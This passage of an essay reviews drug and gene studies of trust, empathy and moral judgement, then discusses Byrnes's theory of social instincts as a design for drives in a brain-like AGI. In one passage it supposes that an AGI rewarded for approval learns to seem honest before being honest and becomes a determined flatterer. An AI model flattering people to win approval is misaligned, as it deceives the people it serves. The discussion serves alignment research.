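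Still, a result that a team predicted and then found in 359 men deserves more confidence than one found by searching the data. Oxytocin probably makes distrustful men somewhat more trusting in an anonymous game. This doesn't confirm the 2005 result, which concerned students in general. Fehr also took part in the experiments of 2005, 2020 and 2026, so an independent team still needs to replicate the selective effect, preferably in a study that includes women and trusting men.

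### Citalopram and the footbridge

Nerve cells release serotonin to signal to one another and then reabsorb it. Citalopram, a widely used antidepressant, slows the reabsorption, so the serotonin acts for longer. In 2010 the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and colleagues tested whether a single dose would change moral judgement. According to NEJM Clinician, their 24 healthy volunteers took three treatments on separate occasions: citalopram, a placebo, and atomoxetine, which raises levels of a different chemical messenger.

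The volunteers judged imaginary dilemmas. *Serotonin regulates our moral judgements* (Bownds, 2010) describes the standard pair. In the Footbridge case, you can save five people from a train by pushing someone in front of it. In the other, you can flip a switch that diverts the train toward one person instead. One person dies to save five in both cases, but pushing is personal and much more upsetting to imagine. Volunteers on citalopram were more likely to say that harms like the push were forbidden, but their answers about less emotional harms, such as flipping the switch, did not change.

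They also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so rejecting an unfair offer punishes the proposer but also means giving up money. Volunteers on citalopram rejected fewer unfair offers, which fits the idea that they had become more reluctant to harm anyone, even someone who had treated them badly.

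John Harris and Sarah Chan concluded that serotonin is a "moral de-enhancer". They objected that extra serotonin turns people against the choice that saves the most lives, makes judgement subject to emotion, and would have bad effects, as in their case of the passenger and the hijacker. In *Normal Human Variation*, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) reply that these objections would still give Harris a reason to favour drugs, just different ones. If raising serotonin makes people worse, lowering it should make them better, and we can already lower it by depriving the body of the tryptophan it needs to make serotonin. And if emotion corrupts moral judgement, everybody's judgement is already corrupt, because everybody's brain contains serotonin.

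They also dispute what the experiment showed. Citalopram changed answers to a narrow kind of dilemma, and nothing suggests that it made people care less about good consequences in general. Even a utilitarian, who thinks we should do whatever produces the most happiness, might want people to find it very hard to push strangers off bridges, because the cases where pushing would help are rare and may be outnumbered by cases where someone wrongly thinks it would. The real passengers on whom Harris and Chan based the hijacking case faced no dilemma. Everyone agreed that somebody should stop the man, and those who stayed in their seats did so because they were afraid.

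This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that drugs could never improve moral judgement. But Kahane and Savulescu go further and argue that we have some reason to raise or lower people's serotonin levels. Natural selection did not optimise these levels for morality, and they vary between people and over the day, so Kahane and Savulescu think it very unlikely that anyone's level is exactly right. They accuse those who would leave it alone of status quo bias, the habit of preferring things as they are.

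Even if someone's serotonin level is imperfect, a particular dose may not improve it. If the level is slightly too low, a small increase would help, but a large one could overshoot and leave him worse off. A doctor would have to know whether the level is too high or too low, and by how much. A doctor can't learn either from the Footbridge results, because people who disagree about whether to push will also disagree about which way the drug should have moved the answers.

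### Paying to avoid electric shocks

Choices with real consequences are better evidence than answers to hypothetical trolley problems. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) gave 89 healthy volunteers either citalopram or a placebo and asked each to make 172 choices between money and mildly painful electric shocks. The money always went to the volunteer, but the shocks would go to the volunteer in some choices and to an anonymous stranger in others. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the experimenters carried it out.

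The team described each person's choices with a model. Leaving out a term for the extra weight people give to losses, the value of switching from one option to the other is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks and κ measures aversion to harm. Someone with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit. As κ approaches 1, a person gives up more and more money to avoid a single shock. Each volunteer had one κ for shocks to himself or herself and another for shocks to the stranger.

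Setting ΔV to zero gives the price per shock at which a person is indifferent, κ/(1 − κ). This price rises more steeply as κ increases. Moving κ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the price from 1 to 1.5, while moving it from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it from 4 to 9. The same change in κ can therefore alter one person's behaviour a little and another's a lot.

Most people in these experiments were more reluctant to hurt a stranger for money than to be hurt themselves, which Crockett and colleagues call hyperaltruism. Volunteers on placebo wanted 35 pence to accept a shock themselves and 44 pence to inflict one on the stranger. Volunteers on citalopram wanted 60 pence and 73 pence, and over the whole experiment they chose 30 fewer shocks for themselves and 35 fewer for the stranger than those on placebo.

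The increase from 44 to 73 pence is less of a moral improvement than it seems, because the volunteers' aversion to their own pain rose just as much and the difference between the two κs did not change. If the drug makes both shocks equally more unpleasant, someone who can spare a stranger a shock by taking one instead will probably choose as they would have before. Doubling every weight in an AGI's reward function would likewise change none of its choices. Citalopram should therefore make people less willing to hurt others for profit, but there is no reason to expect more of them to accept pain in someone else's place.

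That fits one current hypothesis about serotonin, which is that it helps animals hold back from actions that could have bad outcomes, including harm to a stranger or to themselves. According to *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, rats with depleted serotonin become insensitive to punishment, and people with slightly lowered serotonin no longer hold back when something unpleasant is likely to follow.

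Crockett and colleagues gave 86 other volunteers either levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, or a placebo. Levodopa did reduce the extra weight that people gave to the stranger's pain, and those who took it chose about ten more shocks for the stranger. So a drug can change how much others count relative to oneself, although here the change was for the worse.

Everyone in the citalopram group took 30 milligrams, or between 0.31 and 0.62 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Those who received more per kilogram showed a larger effect. This is useful evidence that the drug caused the change, but the team fitted a straight line to a twofold range of doses, so the result cannot show whether larger doses would increase the effect, add nothing or make matters worse. The oxytocin experiments are even less informative about dose, because each one that reported a dose used only one, either 24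 or 32 units.

Hobbs, Murphy and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of acute citalopram on self-referential emotional processing and social cognition*, also found that healthy volunteers behaved more prosocially after one dose of citalopram. The volunteers also remembered more positive things and learned good opinions of other people more readily. Perhaps the drug made them kinder by giving them a more favourable view of everyone, which would change their beliefs and mood more than their concern for others.

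### MDMA and psychedelics

Some philosophers no longer try to adjust single emotions. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (Streicher, Register and colleagues, 2025) summarizes Brian Earp's three requirements for a moral bioenhancer. It must use biological means, do more than turn a particular feeling up or down, and improve a person's moral agency across many situations rather than merely make them cleverer. Earp suggested that psychedelics such as LSD might qualify if people used them in the right way.

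Classic psychedelics stimulate one type of serotonin receptor and temporarily disturb the brain's usual patterns of connection. This may help some people escape habits of thought that harm them or others. Streicher and colleagues list reports of people becoming more patient, more loving towards others and better able to keep perspective when emotions are strong. MDMA, or ecstasy, works mainly by releasing serotonin, dopamine and norepinephrine, and is best known for making people feel close to those around them for a few hours.

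So far these reports are better evidence about feelings than about conduct. Someone may feel love for everyone while on a drug and still be rude to a waiter two days later. To show moral enhancement, researchers would need to measure how people treat others over months, preferably through observers who did not know what anyone had taken. Participants can usually tell LSD from a placebo, and those who expect to become more loving may well report that they have.

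Streicher and colleagues also mention growing concern that these drugs make people more suggestible, and so more vulnerable to unscrupulous therapists or charismatic leaders. If a drug loosens old habits without determining which new ones form, much will depend on who influences its users. With a good teacher it might work like an unusually effective moral education, but a cult leader could use the same effect.

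### Genes

A trait is heritable to the extent that genetic differences account for differences between people. Researchers usually estimate this by comparing identical twins, who share almost all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. Identical twins tend to be more alike than fraternal twins in how trusting and generous they are, so genes probably have some influence. But these comparisons don't show which genes are involved, which a clinic would need to know.

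For years researchers looked for single genes with a plausible connection to social behaviour. Kahane and Savulescu cite a report that variants of COMT, a gene involved in the dopamine system, predicted how much people gave to charity. The oxytocin receptor gene was an even more obvious candidate, but Nave and colleagues report that large studies did not find consistent links between oxytocin-related variants and trust.

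Some researchers think the genes matter only in combination. Koyama, Nawa and colleagues (2024), in *Epistatic interactions between oxytocin- and dopamine-related genes and trust*, studied 348 adults and found an interaction between a variant of the oxytocin receptor gene, a variant of COMT and the person's sex. This could be real, but the sample was small for such a complicated pattern. A person can carry zero, one or two copies of each variant, so there are nine genetic combinations, or eighteen groups when men and women are separated. Each group had an average of 19 people, with fewer in the groups formed from the 114 men. Given the history of the oxytocin spray, it would be unwise to rely on this result until another team has repeated it in a much larger sample.

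Neither embryo selection nor gene editing can now make a child predictably kinder. Parents who use IVF can have their embryos' DNA tested and choose which one to implant. To choose a more prosocial child, they would need a genetic score that predicted prosocial behaviour, and the oxytocin variants do not provide one. Even with such a score, they could choose only among the few embryos they had, which would differ less than strangers do because they have the same parents. Gene editing could in principle introduce variants that neither parent carries. But if thousands of variants each have a tiny influence, as is typical of psychological traits, changing one or two would make no noticeable difference, and nobody knows how to change thousands safely.

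### From a dose to a disposition

For a distrustful man who would normally entrust 6 of his 12 euros to a stranger, a 15% increase is 90 cents. That is a respectable result for a nasal spray, but much smaller than the changes Persson and Savulescu think humanity needs. Kahane and Savulescu point out that small effects can still matter if they spread across a whole population, but the oxytocin effect seems to disappear when researchers test people in general.

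An even larger gap in the evidence is whether the effects last. A prosocial disposition is a lasting tendency, but the main experiments on oxytocin and citalopram gave people one dose and tested them the same day. Millions of people take citalopram or similar drugs for months or years, and Kahane and Savulescu infer that these patients are already morally different, for better or worse. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from the effects of a single dose on healthy volunteers. The brain may adapt to a drug over time, and a patient whose depression lifts may treat people better for that reason alone.

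The effects also depend on what people are like beforehand. Oxytocin seems to help men who lack trust. But the 2010 citalopram results depended on volunteers who were already high in concern for others, and Kahane and Savulescu note that those low in concern did not change their moral decisions. If this holds more generally, the people who most need such a drug would benefit least from it. Dolan (August 2026) reported in *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences* that oxytocin increased donations among men who had experienced more adversity in childhood and had the opposite effect on other men. A government that gave everyone the same dose might make some people more generous and others less so. Oxytocin can also affect how people treat their own group compared with outsiders.

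It is also uncertain how much a laboratory test reveals about moral conduct. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* (Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler, 2012) suggests that moral judgement and moral action are only weakly related. To act morally, a person must notice that a situation calls for a moral choice, care enough to make the right one and carry it through. Someone who says that pushing a man off a footbridge is forbidden has shown only the ability to judge.

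Choices with real money or real shocks are better tests, but researchers still have to decide which choice is the moral one. In *The Neuroscience of Moral Decision Making*, Crockett recalls that the prevailing view at the start of this work was that punishing unfair people is moral. By that standard, the volunteers who accepted more unfair offers on citalopram had become less moral because they left unfair people unpunished, but they had become more moral if what matters is avoiding harm.

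The same doubt applies to trust, because whether it is wise to trust people depends on whether they are honest. Kosfeld and colleagues acknowledged that selfish people might misuse their finding to make others more trusting. In their game, each extra unit that an investor sends gives the trustee three more, and the trustees who had taken oxytocin were no more generous in returning them.

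## How social drives could be built and strengthened in an AGI

Programmers would need a theory of how concern for others arises in the brain before they could build or strengthen social drives in a brain-like AGI. Byrnes proposes one in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024, last revised May 2026).

### Concepts without labels

The theory tries to solve what Byrnes calls the symbol-grounding problem, which he illustrates in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a chapter of his introduction to the safety of brain-like AGI. An acquaintance named Rita says something about politics that implies you are stupid, and it hurts. If the cortex learns everything from scratch, as Byrnes believes, then your concepts of Rita, politics and insults all formed after you were born. Your genes contain no information about which neurons would come to represent Rita, so they could not have wired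 these concepts to a circuit that makes insults painful. The brain could learn the connection only if it had some signal that separates right answers from wrong ones.

An AGI's programmers would have the same difficulty. They might want to write code that issues reward whenever a friend is happy, but the trained system would contain no variable called "friend is happy". It would contain an enormous number of learned entries such as, in Byrnes's illustration, "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184".

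### How a thought can trigger reward

Spiders are a simpler case than people. The brainstem can respond directly to a spider in view, because a crude detector for certain shapes and movements is enough. This detector makes mistakes, like responding to centipedes and missing an odd-looking spider that sits still. But people also get nervous when someone tells them there is a spider behind them, and no detector could respond to that directly.

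Byrnes explains this with a "short-term predictor", a small learning mechanism that learns to predict a particular brainstem reaction, such as a jolt of alarm, from activity in the cortex. The error in each prediction adjusts the predictor. After enough encounters with spiders, the thought of one is enough to make the predictor fire, whether it came from sight, a warning or a memory. The prediction can then trigger the brainstem's reaction by itself, which leads to real punishment.

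*Social drives 1* uses the example of a woman who sees a spider and shuts her eyes to explain why the prediction has to come before the reward. Without such a predictor, her fear might last a little while, because a room with an unseen spider resembles a room with a visible one. But no punishment would follow while her eyes were shut, so she would soon learn that shutting them solves the problem. With the predictor, her belief that the spider is still there keeps producing punishment, so she still wants to get away from it. In the same way, people can feel bad about a friend suffering in another country, or feel a rush of pleasure when they realise that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment.

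### The compassion and spite circuit

Suppose Tom notices his friend Zoe across the room, looking miserable. Crude detectors in his brainstem respond to her face, as others would to her voice, touch or the way she walks. This response triggers what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex, which draws Tom's attention to Zoe and away from the state of his own body. Because a short-term predictor has learned to anticipate this reflex, just thinking about Zoe can trigger it too.

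Tom's brain then briefly simulates her feeling. Over the years, his cortex has formed concepts such as pleasure and tension from the signals of his own body. One predictor learns only when he is paying attention to those signals, so it learns which concepts go with actual pleasure or displeasure and, in effect, labels them. AI researchers use a similar tool, the linear probe, to find where a trained network represents something.

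When the reflex draws Tom's attention away from his body, these concepts no longer have to match what he feels, and his other thoughts can activate them. He is thinking about Zoe, and he has learned that slumped shoulders go with feeling bad, so his concept of displeasure becomes active and the predictor fires. A gate lets this signal through only while the reflex lasts, which keeps Zoe's displeasure separate from Tom's own. The predictor also stops learning during the reflex. Otherwise it would gradually learn that the concept of displeasure is often active when Tom feels fine, and it would stop responding to that concept.

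Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation", but it involves much less than ordinary empathy. Tom doesn't have to imagine Zoe's situation or feel miserable himself. The reaction is also involuntary, like recognising a chair when he looks at one. It can lead to cruelty as easily as to kindness, depending on a setting in the steering subsystem that runs from friend to enemy. If Tom's brain classes Zoe as a friend, her displeasure punishes him and her pleasure rewards him. If it classes her as an enemy, the effects are reversed. Byrnes thinks the setting depends partly on whether good things tend to happen in the other person's company, and he leaves the other influences open.

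Finally, bodily arousal, a jump in alertness that lasts a fraction of a second, multiplies the result. Tom may feel equally friendly towards his neighbour and his boss, but more is at stake with his boss, so he reacts more strongly to his boss's mood. In a simplified form, the reward from one such moment is

r = F × A × P

where P is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, F is the friend-or-enemy setting and A is arousal. If Zoe's misery gives a P of −2 and Tom's arousal is 1.5, he gets a reward of −3 when she is a friend (F = 1) and +3 when she is an enemy (F = −1).

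### Four rewards from one circuit

Byrnes classifies the situations in which this circuit produces reward by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about the circuit's owner at the time.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want my friend to feel good | Approval Reward: I want my friend to think well of me |
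| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want my enemy to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight with my enemy |

The wish for approval doesn't need a separate mechanism. The reflex fires especially often when someone makes eye contact with Tom or comes over to talk to him. At those moments the other person is usually thinking about Tom, so any pleasure he detects is probably about him. After thousands of such moments, Tom wants people to be happy and also to like him.

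Byrnes suspects that the drives in the friend and enemy rows depend on different groups of neurons, while the two columns show the same circuit in different everyday situations. If he is right, an engineer could probably remove spite and leave kindness intact, but would find it harder to strengthen sympathy without also strengthening the craving for approval.

### Evidence and objections

Solid biological evidence supports some of this. Nearly all animals have innate behaviours towards their own species, such as mating, fighting and parenting, so they must have some innate way to recognise its members. Researchers have found small groups of neurons in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate aggression, parenting and sociability, according to Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026). The claim that humans have similar groups is an inference, though a reasonable one.

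Scientists disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* lists the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a supporter of the idea, and Steven Pinker and most other evolutionary psychologists, who hold that evolution supplies specialised mental modules, as likely strong opponents. If the modular view is right, the human brain may never have had to solve the symbol-grounding problem in the form Byrnes describes, but the programmers of an AGI that did learn from scratch would still have to.

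The rest of the circuit is conjecture. Byrnes can only guess where in the brain the reflex, the labelling predictor and the friend-or-enemy setting might be. To look for the reflex, he suggests finding the brain's innate face detector, tracing where its signals go and studying those groups of neurons one at a time. He becomes less confident as the article proceeds, and he calls his accounts of particular instincts "oversimplified at best". Experiments with rats are suggestive, since rats will free a trapped companion only if they feel friendly towards it. But Byrnes concedes that a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, which would require no simulation.

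One reader of the article doubted that the thoughts "I'm happy" and "she's happy" are similar enough for a label learned on the first to apply to the second, and suggested that people rely on facial cues instead. Byrnes replied that the two thoughts overlap in the same way as "I am juggling" and "you are juggling", and that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. The point about blind people is a good reply about faces, but it doesn't rule out an innate response to tone of voice, which blind people can hear.

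The same reader asked why people don't spend all day rewarding themselves by pretending that everyone is happy. Byrnes answered that we can't believe things at will, because what we perceive and know constrains what we can think, although people do sometimes talk themselves into a comforting belief. He also explained why wishing that Sally were happy doesn't feel like Sally being happy, but part of that explanation relies on details of brain algorithms that he declines to publish, so outsiders can't assess that part.

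Other critics think Byrnes proposes too much innate circuitry. He sketched a circuit that makes small children afraid of strangers. A commenter on *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* replied that children might not need such a circuit, since they learn early that some things move by themselves and are hard to predict. If many social reactions are learned this way, an AGI's reward function would contain fewer social settings to adjust than Byrnes hopes.

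*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* proposes that people constantly simulate one another in order to get along, and that these simulations carry a weak drive to give others what they want. If so, an AI that became good at simulating people would be partway to caring about them. On Byrnes's account, any concern that came with the simulation would fade unless something rewarded it. Con men also count somewhat against the hypothesis, since they understand people well and still exploit them, although they may have a weak drive to help that greed outweighs.

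The underlying question in this dispute is whether motives can come from anything except reward. Byrnes points to MuZero, a program that learns to play games. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and certainly wouldn't start fighting for justice. This seems right for AGIs that learn as MuZero does, the kind Byrnes has in mind, but it doesn't show whether human brains work that way.

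### What turning it up could mean

Someone who wanted to strengthen an AGI's concern for others could change several different things in this circuit. Its total contribution to the AGI's reward over a day is roughly

w × (F₁A₁P₁ + F₂A₂P₂ + F₃A₃P₃ + …)

with one term for each time the reflex fires, and w for the strength of the drive.

The simplest change is to raise w, which gives everything the circuit rewards or punishes more weight relative to the AGI's other drives, such as curiosity and self-preservation. The balance within the circuit stays the same, so an AGI that cared twice as much about approval as about sympathy would continue to do so. A friend's suffering also becomes more unpleasant to think about, which strengthens both the motive to help and the motive to look away. Byrnes gives the example of someone who stops seeing a friend because the friend is always miserable.

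Making the detector more sensitive adds terms to the sum, which can change what kind of person or machine results. Byrnes imagines a woman, Phoebe, who barely reacts to people at the edge of her vision but reacts reliably when someone catches her eye. If her reflex fires 100 times a day, 80 of them while the other person is thinking about her, she will learn mostly to want approval. If she were more sensitive to people in the background, the reflex might fire another 100 times, always at people who haven't noticed her. Approval would still account for 80 of the moments, but sympathy would account for 120 instead of 20. Doubling w would have left the ratio of approval to sympathy at four to one. A more sensitive detector may also respond to things that are not people.

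Raising arousal in a brain would probably not have the same effect as raising w, even though doubling every A in the formula is equivalent to doubling w. Byrnes thinks arousal may make all good things seem better and all bad things seem worse. If so, a general increase would strengthen the other drives too and leave the balance between them much as it was. He also thinks very high arousal is unpleasant in itself, a state people describe as being overwhelmed. This is his tentative explanation of why many autistic people avoid eye contact and, as he understands it, care less about being admired while having more typical levels of compassion. More arousal could therefore reduce contact with other people and give the circuit fewer occasions to fire. A programmer could avoid this by applying the multiplier only to social reward, but that would be the same as raising w.

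The last possibility is to leave the reward function alone and edit what the AGI has learned to want. Programmers might find the entry that represents helping people and increase the value attached to it. This would work immediately, but it would not last in a system that keeps learning. In the simplest learning rules, each experience moves the value of an action part of the way towards the reward that actually follows:

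new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Let α be 0.1, and suppose that the programmers set the value of helping at 10 while the reward for it is zero. After seven occasions the value is below 5, and after 22 it is below 1, because the AGI learns from experience that helping people brings no reward. The edited desire would survive only if something else kept rewarding it, such as the approval of the people helped.

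Under the same rule, raising w takes effect slowly. If the reward for helping doubles from 10 to 20, the learned value reaches only about 15 after seven occasions. Programmers who tested the AGI the day after a change could badly underestimate its effect, just as a single-dose experiment may show little about what a drug does over several months.

### What programmers would have to build

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* lists three ingredients that an AGI would need. The first is a set of concepts for human emotions, with labels that the reward function can use. Byrnes considers three ways to get them:

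- Programmers could copy the biological solution, so that the AGI has human-like emotions itself and a predictor labels them.
- They could let the AGI watch a great many videos of people, wait for it to form its own concepts of human emotions, and then find those concepts inside it and label them. The research field that develops such methods is called interpretability.
- They could write the concepts by hand.

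He thinks the third option may not make sense. A list of emotions is easy to write, but a useful concept of embarrassment has to connect with blushing, spilt wine, forgotten names and many other things that can only be learned from experience. He leans towards interpretability. All three approaches would benefit from a full account of how human emotions and moods work, which nobody has.

Byrnes has elsewhere warned against relying too much on interpretability. Some of what a mind learns may be impossible to describe, like the tricks of a charismatic salesperson. There may be millions of entries to examine, they keep changing as the AGI learns, and a company that stops to examine them may lose to one that doesn't. The constant change matters a great deal here, but the number of entries matters less, because the programmers would need to find perhaps a few dozen emotions and could ignore the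 rest.

Labelling an AGI's concepts leads to what Byrnes calls the visceral reaction updating dilemma. Suppose the programmers have labelled the AGI's concept of human happiness. If they keep correcting the label with new examples, the AGI will eventually meet situations, perhaps involving technology it has invented, in which the examples no longer capture what the programmers meant. If they stop correcting it, the AGI's understanding of the world will keep changing while the label stays fixed, until the label no longer means what it did.

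Geese show how the second course can work and how it can fail. A gosling learns what its mother looks like between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and Byrnes proposes that this learning then stops for good. The gosling nearly always learns to follow a goose, but it will follow a boot if that is the first suitable object it sees. Stopping early is safe enough for goslings, whose world changes little, but an AGI might later revise its whole concept of a person. Byrnes finds both courses hard to accept and tentatively prefers to keep updating.

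Second, the AGI must actually use these concepts when it thinks about people. The only plausible plan Byrnes sees for this is to imitate the social attention reflex. The reflex may be the easiest part to build, since ordinary machine learning can already detect faces and speech. He would probably add a small reward for paying attention to people at all.

The third is that thoughts about people's feelings must trigger reward. Videos could give the AGI Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, because nobody in a video is thinking about the AGI. For Approval Reward, it would have to interact with live people, who might give it a problem and say "great!" when it solved it. The programmers could therefore adjust the balance between the two drives partly by choosing how much of each kind of experience the AGI gets. They could also choose whose approval it wants by having the software recognise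 particular people.

They could not easily choose how the AGI would win that approval. Say they pick a man called Hugh. Hugh will sometimes approve because the AGI was honest and sometimes because it told him what he wanted to hear, and these occasions have only his approval in common. Byrnes expects the AGI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because seeming honest is easier. Strengthening Approval Reward in such a system could make it a more determined flatterer. Byrnes would rather start with an AGI that innately hates being confused and loves to understand things. It would come to admire people who share that love, and then take pride in being like them. He attributes his own scrupulous honesty to a similar process, though he is still unsure about some details of the mechanism.

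Spite seems easy to leave out, because the programmers could fix the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". The AGI could still stand up to a bully, out of sympathy for the victim. But the circuit identifies other people's feelings using concepts formed from the AGI's own, so an AGI that had never felt spite might fail to recognise it in others. Byrnes wonders whether the AGI would need a very low level of spite, perhaps only during training.

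### Exact code and blunt drugs

Serotonin acts throughout the brain, so citalopram affects many circuits at once. The drug made Crockett's volunteers give up more money to avoid shocks, and in Byrnes's terms it might have done so by raising w on several drives together, increasing arousal, or changing what people expected the shocks to feel like. Byrnes also speculates, without a strong opinion, that serotonin might help to draw attention away from the body during the social attention reflex. In that case, citalopram could alter the simulation of other people's feelings without changing the reward. The experiment cannot show which of these explanations is correct.

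Programmers could change w and nothing else, which is an advantage only if the code contains a w that does what they think it does. If they have mislabelled the AGI's concept of happiness and attached the reward to smiling, increasing w will make the AGI value smiles more. A doctor who prescribes a drug with an unknown mechanism at least knows that the patient's idea of happiness is roughly the same as everyone else's. The patient's brain supplies that concept, but an AGI's programmers would have to make sure themselves that the reward was attached to the right one.

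### Learning from differences between people

Byrnes hopes to learn more about the settings from human personality. He believes people differ partly because their innate drives and reflexes differ in strength. Genes set those strengths, much as source code would in an AGI, and an adult's character is like the trained system that results. If researchers could learn which settings produce people who care about the truth and respect what others want, programmers might copy them. *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), by the pseudonymous Slime Mold Time Mold, reaches a similar view from a different theory, in which each drive casts votes on what to do next. A person's status drive may have so many votes that they put great effort into status games, or so few that they can seem hardly aware of status.

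Byrnes thinks the wish for admiration is innate, and cites as evidence that it varies a lot between people and seems to be nearly absent in some psychopaths. Sensitivity to pain also varies, whereas almost everyone learns to scratch an itch with their fingernails. This is weak evidence, because many learned things vary just as much, such as whether someone plays the piano. His better arguments include how early children start to crave admiration and how often people crave it when it brings no practical benefit.

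Different settings can produce the same character, which is a harder problem for the plan. A very kind woman might have strong Sympathy Reward, a sensitive detector, or little interest in status, or she might have grown up among people who admired kindness. All of these women would get the same score on a personality questionnaire, but a programmer would need to know which of these causes to copy. Twin studies could help separate the effects of genes and upbringing, but they would not show which drive the genes affect.

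The theory makes predictions that researchers could check. For example, people with low arousal, such as extraverts and thrill-seekers, should tend to care more about status relative to compassion, because it takes a strong stimulus like eye contact to set off their reflex. Byrnes made this prediction in a footnote, called it weak and did not check it. In July 2026 he said he hoped to do the personality project next, but he had listed no post about it by the end of August.

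Even a complete theory of personality would cover only the settings that people have. If nobody has ever had twice the Sympathy Reward of the kindest known person, studying people can't directly show how such a mind would behave.

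## Stronger concern and wider concern

Engineers who built a mind more sympathetic than any known person would still have to decide whom it sympathised with. A devoted mother may feel more concern than most people do and direct nearly all of it at her own children. The scope of a drive is the set of beings it responds to and how much each of them counts. Persson and Savulescu's complaint about human nature is largely about scope, since most people care a good deal about their friends and very little about strangers. But raising w in an AGI's reward function changes only the drive's strength, and it is unclear whether a drug would change strength or scope.

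### A friend, a stranger and an enemy

An invented example shows how far strength can make up for narrow scope. Suppose a woman's concern for someone equals a strength multiplied by a weight. The weight is 1.0 for a friend, 0.2 for a stranger and −0.1 for an enemy. The negative weight means she would rather the enemy were worse off. Helping or harming anyone takes time and trouble that she values at 0.3, so she acts only when the outcome matters more than that to her.

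| Strength | Value to her of helping the friend | Value of helping the stranger | Value of harming the enemy | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Helps the friend |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Helps the friend and the stranger |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Helps both and harms the enemy |

Doubling the strength benefits the stranger, even though the friend still counts five times as much. Quadrupling it makes harming the enemy worthwhile to her, although her hatred of him has not grown relative to her love for her friends. She starts to help strangers once the strength passes 1.5 and to harm enemies once it passes 3, so between those points amplification does only good. A more spiteful woman, with a weight of −0.2 for her enemy, would start doing both at 1.5.

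Strength doesn't affect her choice when she can help only one of two people. She chooses the stranger over the friend only if the stranger's need is more than five times as great, whether her strength is 1 or 100.

Suppose she has time for one good deed. A stranger in serious trouble needs twice the usual help, which is worth 0.4 to her, and a friend wants a small favour worth 0.25. She helps the stranger, and she would still do so if a drug doubled all her concern, because the values would be 0.8 and 0.5. But if the drug doubled only the weight on friends, the favour would be worth 0.5 and helping the stranger still 0.4, so she would do the favour. It therefore matters a great deal whether a treatment multiplies all of a person's concern or only their concern for friends.

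### Dutch names and foreign names

In *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011), the psychologist Carsten De Dreu and his colleagues tested whether oxytocin makes people favour their own group. They ran five double-blind experiments in which a total of 280 Dutch men took a nasal spray of either the hormone or a placebo.

The first two experiments measured reaction times. Scientific American's *A Love-Hate Relationship?* explains that the men pressed one key for positive words or Dutch names, such as Maarten, and another for negative words or foreign names. The researchers then reversed the pairing, so that foreign names shared a key with positive words. A man who associates his countrymen with good things will be quicker with the first arrangement. Men on oxytocin linked Dutch names to positive words faster, whether the foreign names were Arab or German. There was also significant evidence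 that they linked Arab names to negative words more often, and weaker evidence that they did so with German names.

In the third experiment, 66 men looked at pictures of Dutch and Middle Eastern people and rated how strongly each person would feel various emotions. People tend to think that outsiders feel basic emotions such as fear, but that they feel less of the emotions people consider uniquely human, such as hope or embarrassment. According to National Geographic's *No love for outsiders*, men on the placebo showed this bias, and men on oxytocin showed it more strongly.

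The last two experiments used dilemmas like the runaway train, in which the men could sacrifice one person to save five unnamed people. The one person had a Dutch, Arab or German name. Men on oxytocin were less willing to sacrifice a Dutchman than a foreigner. Compared with men on the placebo, they spared more Dutchmen but did not sacrifice more foreigners. In a real emergency, this extra concern for the Dutchman would have led to the deaths of the five unnamed people.

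De Dreu and his colleagues concluded that oxytocin promotes favouritism towards one's own group and, to a lesser extent, a lower opinion of other groups. The psychologist Jennifer Bartz, who was not involved, told National Geographic that the hormone was amplifying a bias the men already had. Her explanation fits the emotion ratings but probably not the dilemmas, because National Geographic also reports that men on the placebo were equally willing to sacrifice the one person whatever his name. If so, oxytocin can't just have strengthened the men's concern, since doubling two equal concerns leaves them equal. It must have changed how much they cared about the Dutchman compared with the foreigner.

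Chen, Kumsta and Heinrichs objected in a letter to the same journal that goodwill "is not a fixed pie". A man can become fonder of the Dutch without becoming less fond of Germans. De Dreu's team answered, in the title of *Reply to Chen et al* (2011), that goodwill may be unlimited but that the goodwill oxytocin induces is not. Both sides have a point in the example of the woman with time for one good deed. When the drug makes her fonder of her friends, she likes the stranger as much as before, but she helps a friend instead of him.

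A more basic problem is that the five experiments were small, averaging 56 men each, split between oxytocin and placebo. The early experiments on trust were about as small, and larger ones often failed to confirm their results. The five experiments also measured only key presses, ratings and choices about imaginary deaths. They provide some evidence about how oxytocin changes men's associations, but much weaker evidence that it would make anyone treat a real foreigner worse.

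### When outsiders benefit

Other experiments have found that oxytocin can increase concern for outsiders too. *Endogenous Oxytocin Release Eliminates In-Group Bias in Monetary Transfers With Perspective-Taking* (Terris, Beavin and colleagues, 2018) describes one in which Jewish Israelis who took oxytocin felt more empathy for Palestinians in pain, but no more for fellow Jewish Israelis. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which oxytocin increased trust in members of one's own group without reducing trust in outsiders. That analysis is older than the large trust experiments, so its estimate of the increase is probably too high. Its finding about outsiders also doesn't show that oxytocin makes people more likely to help them.

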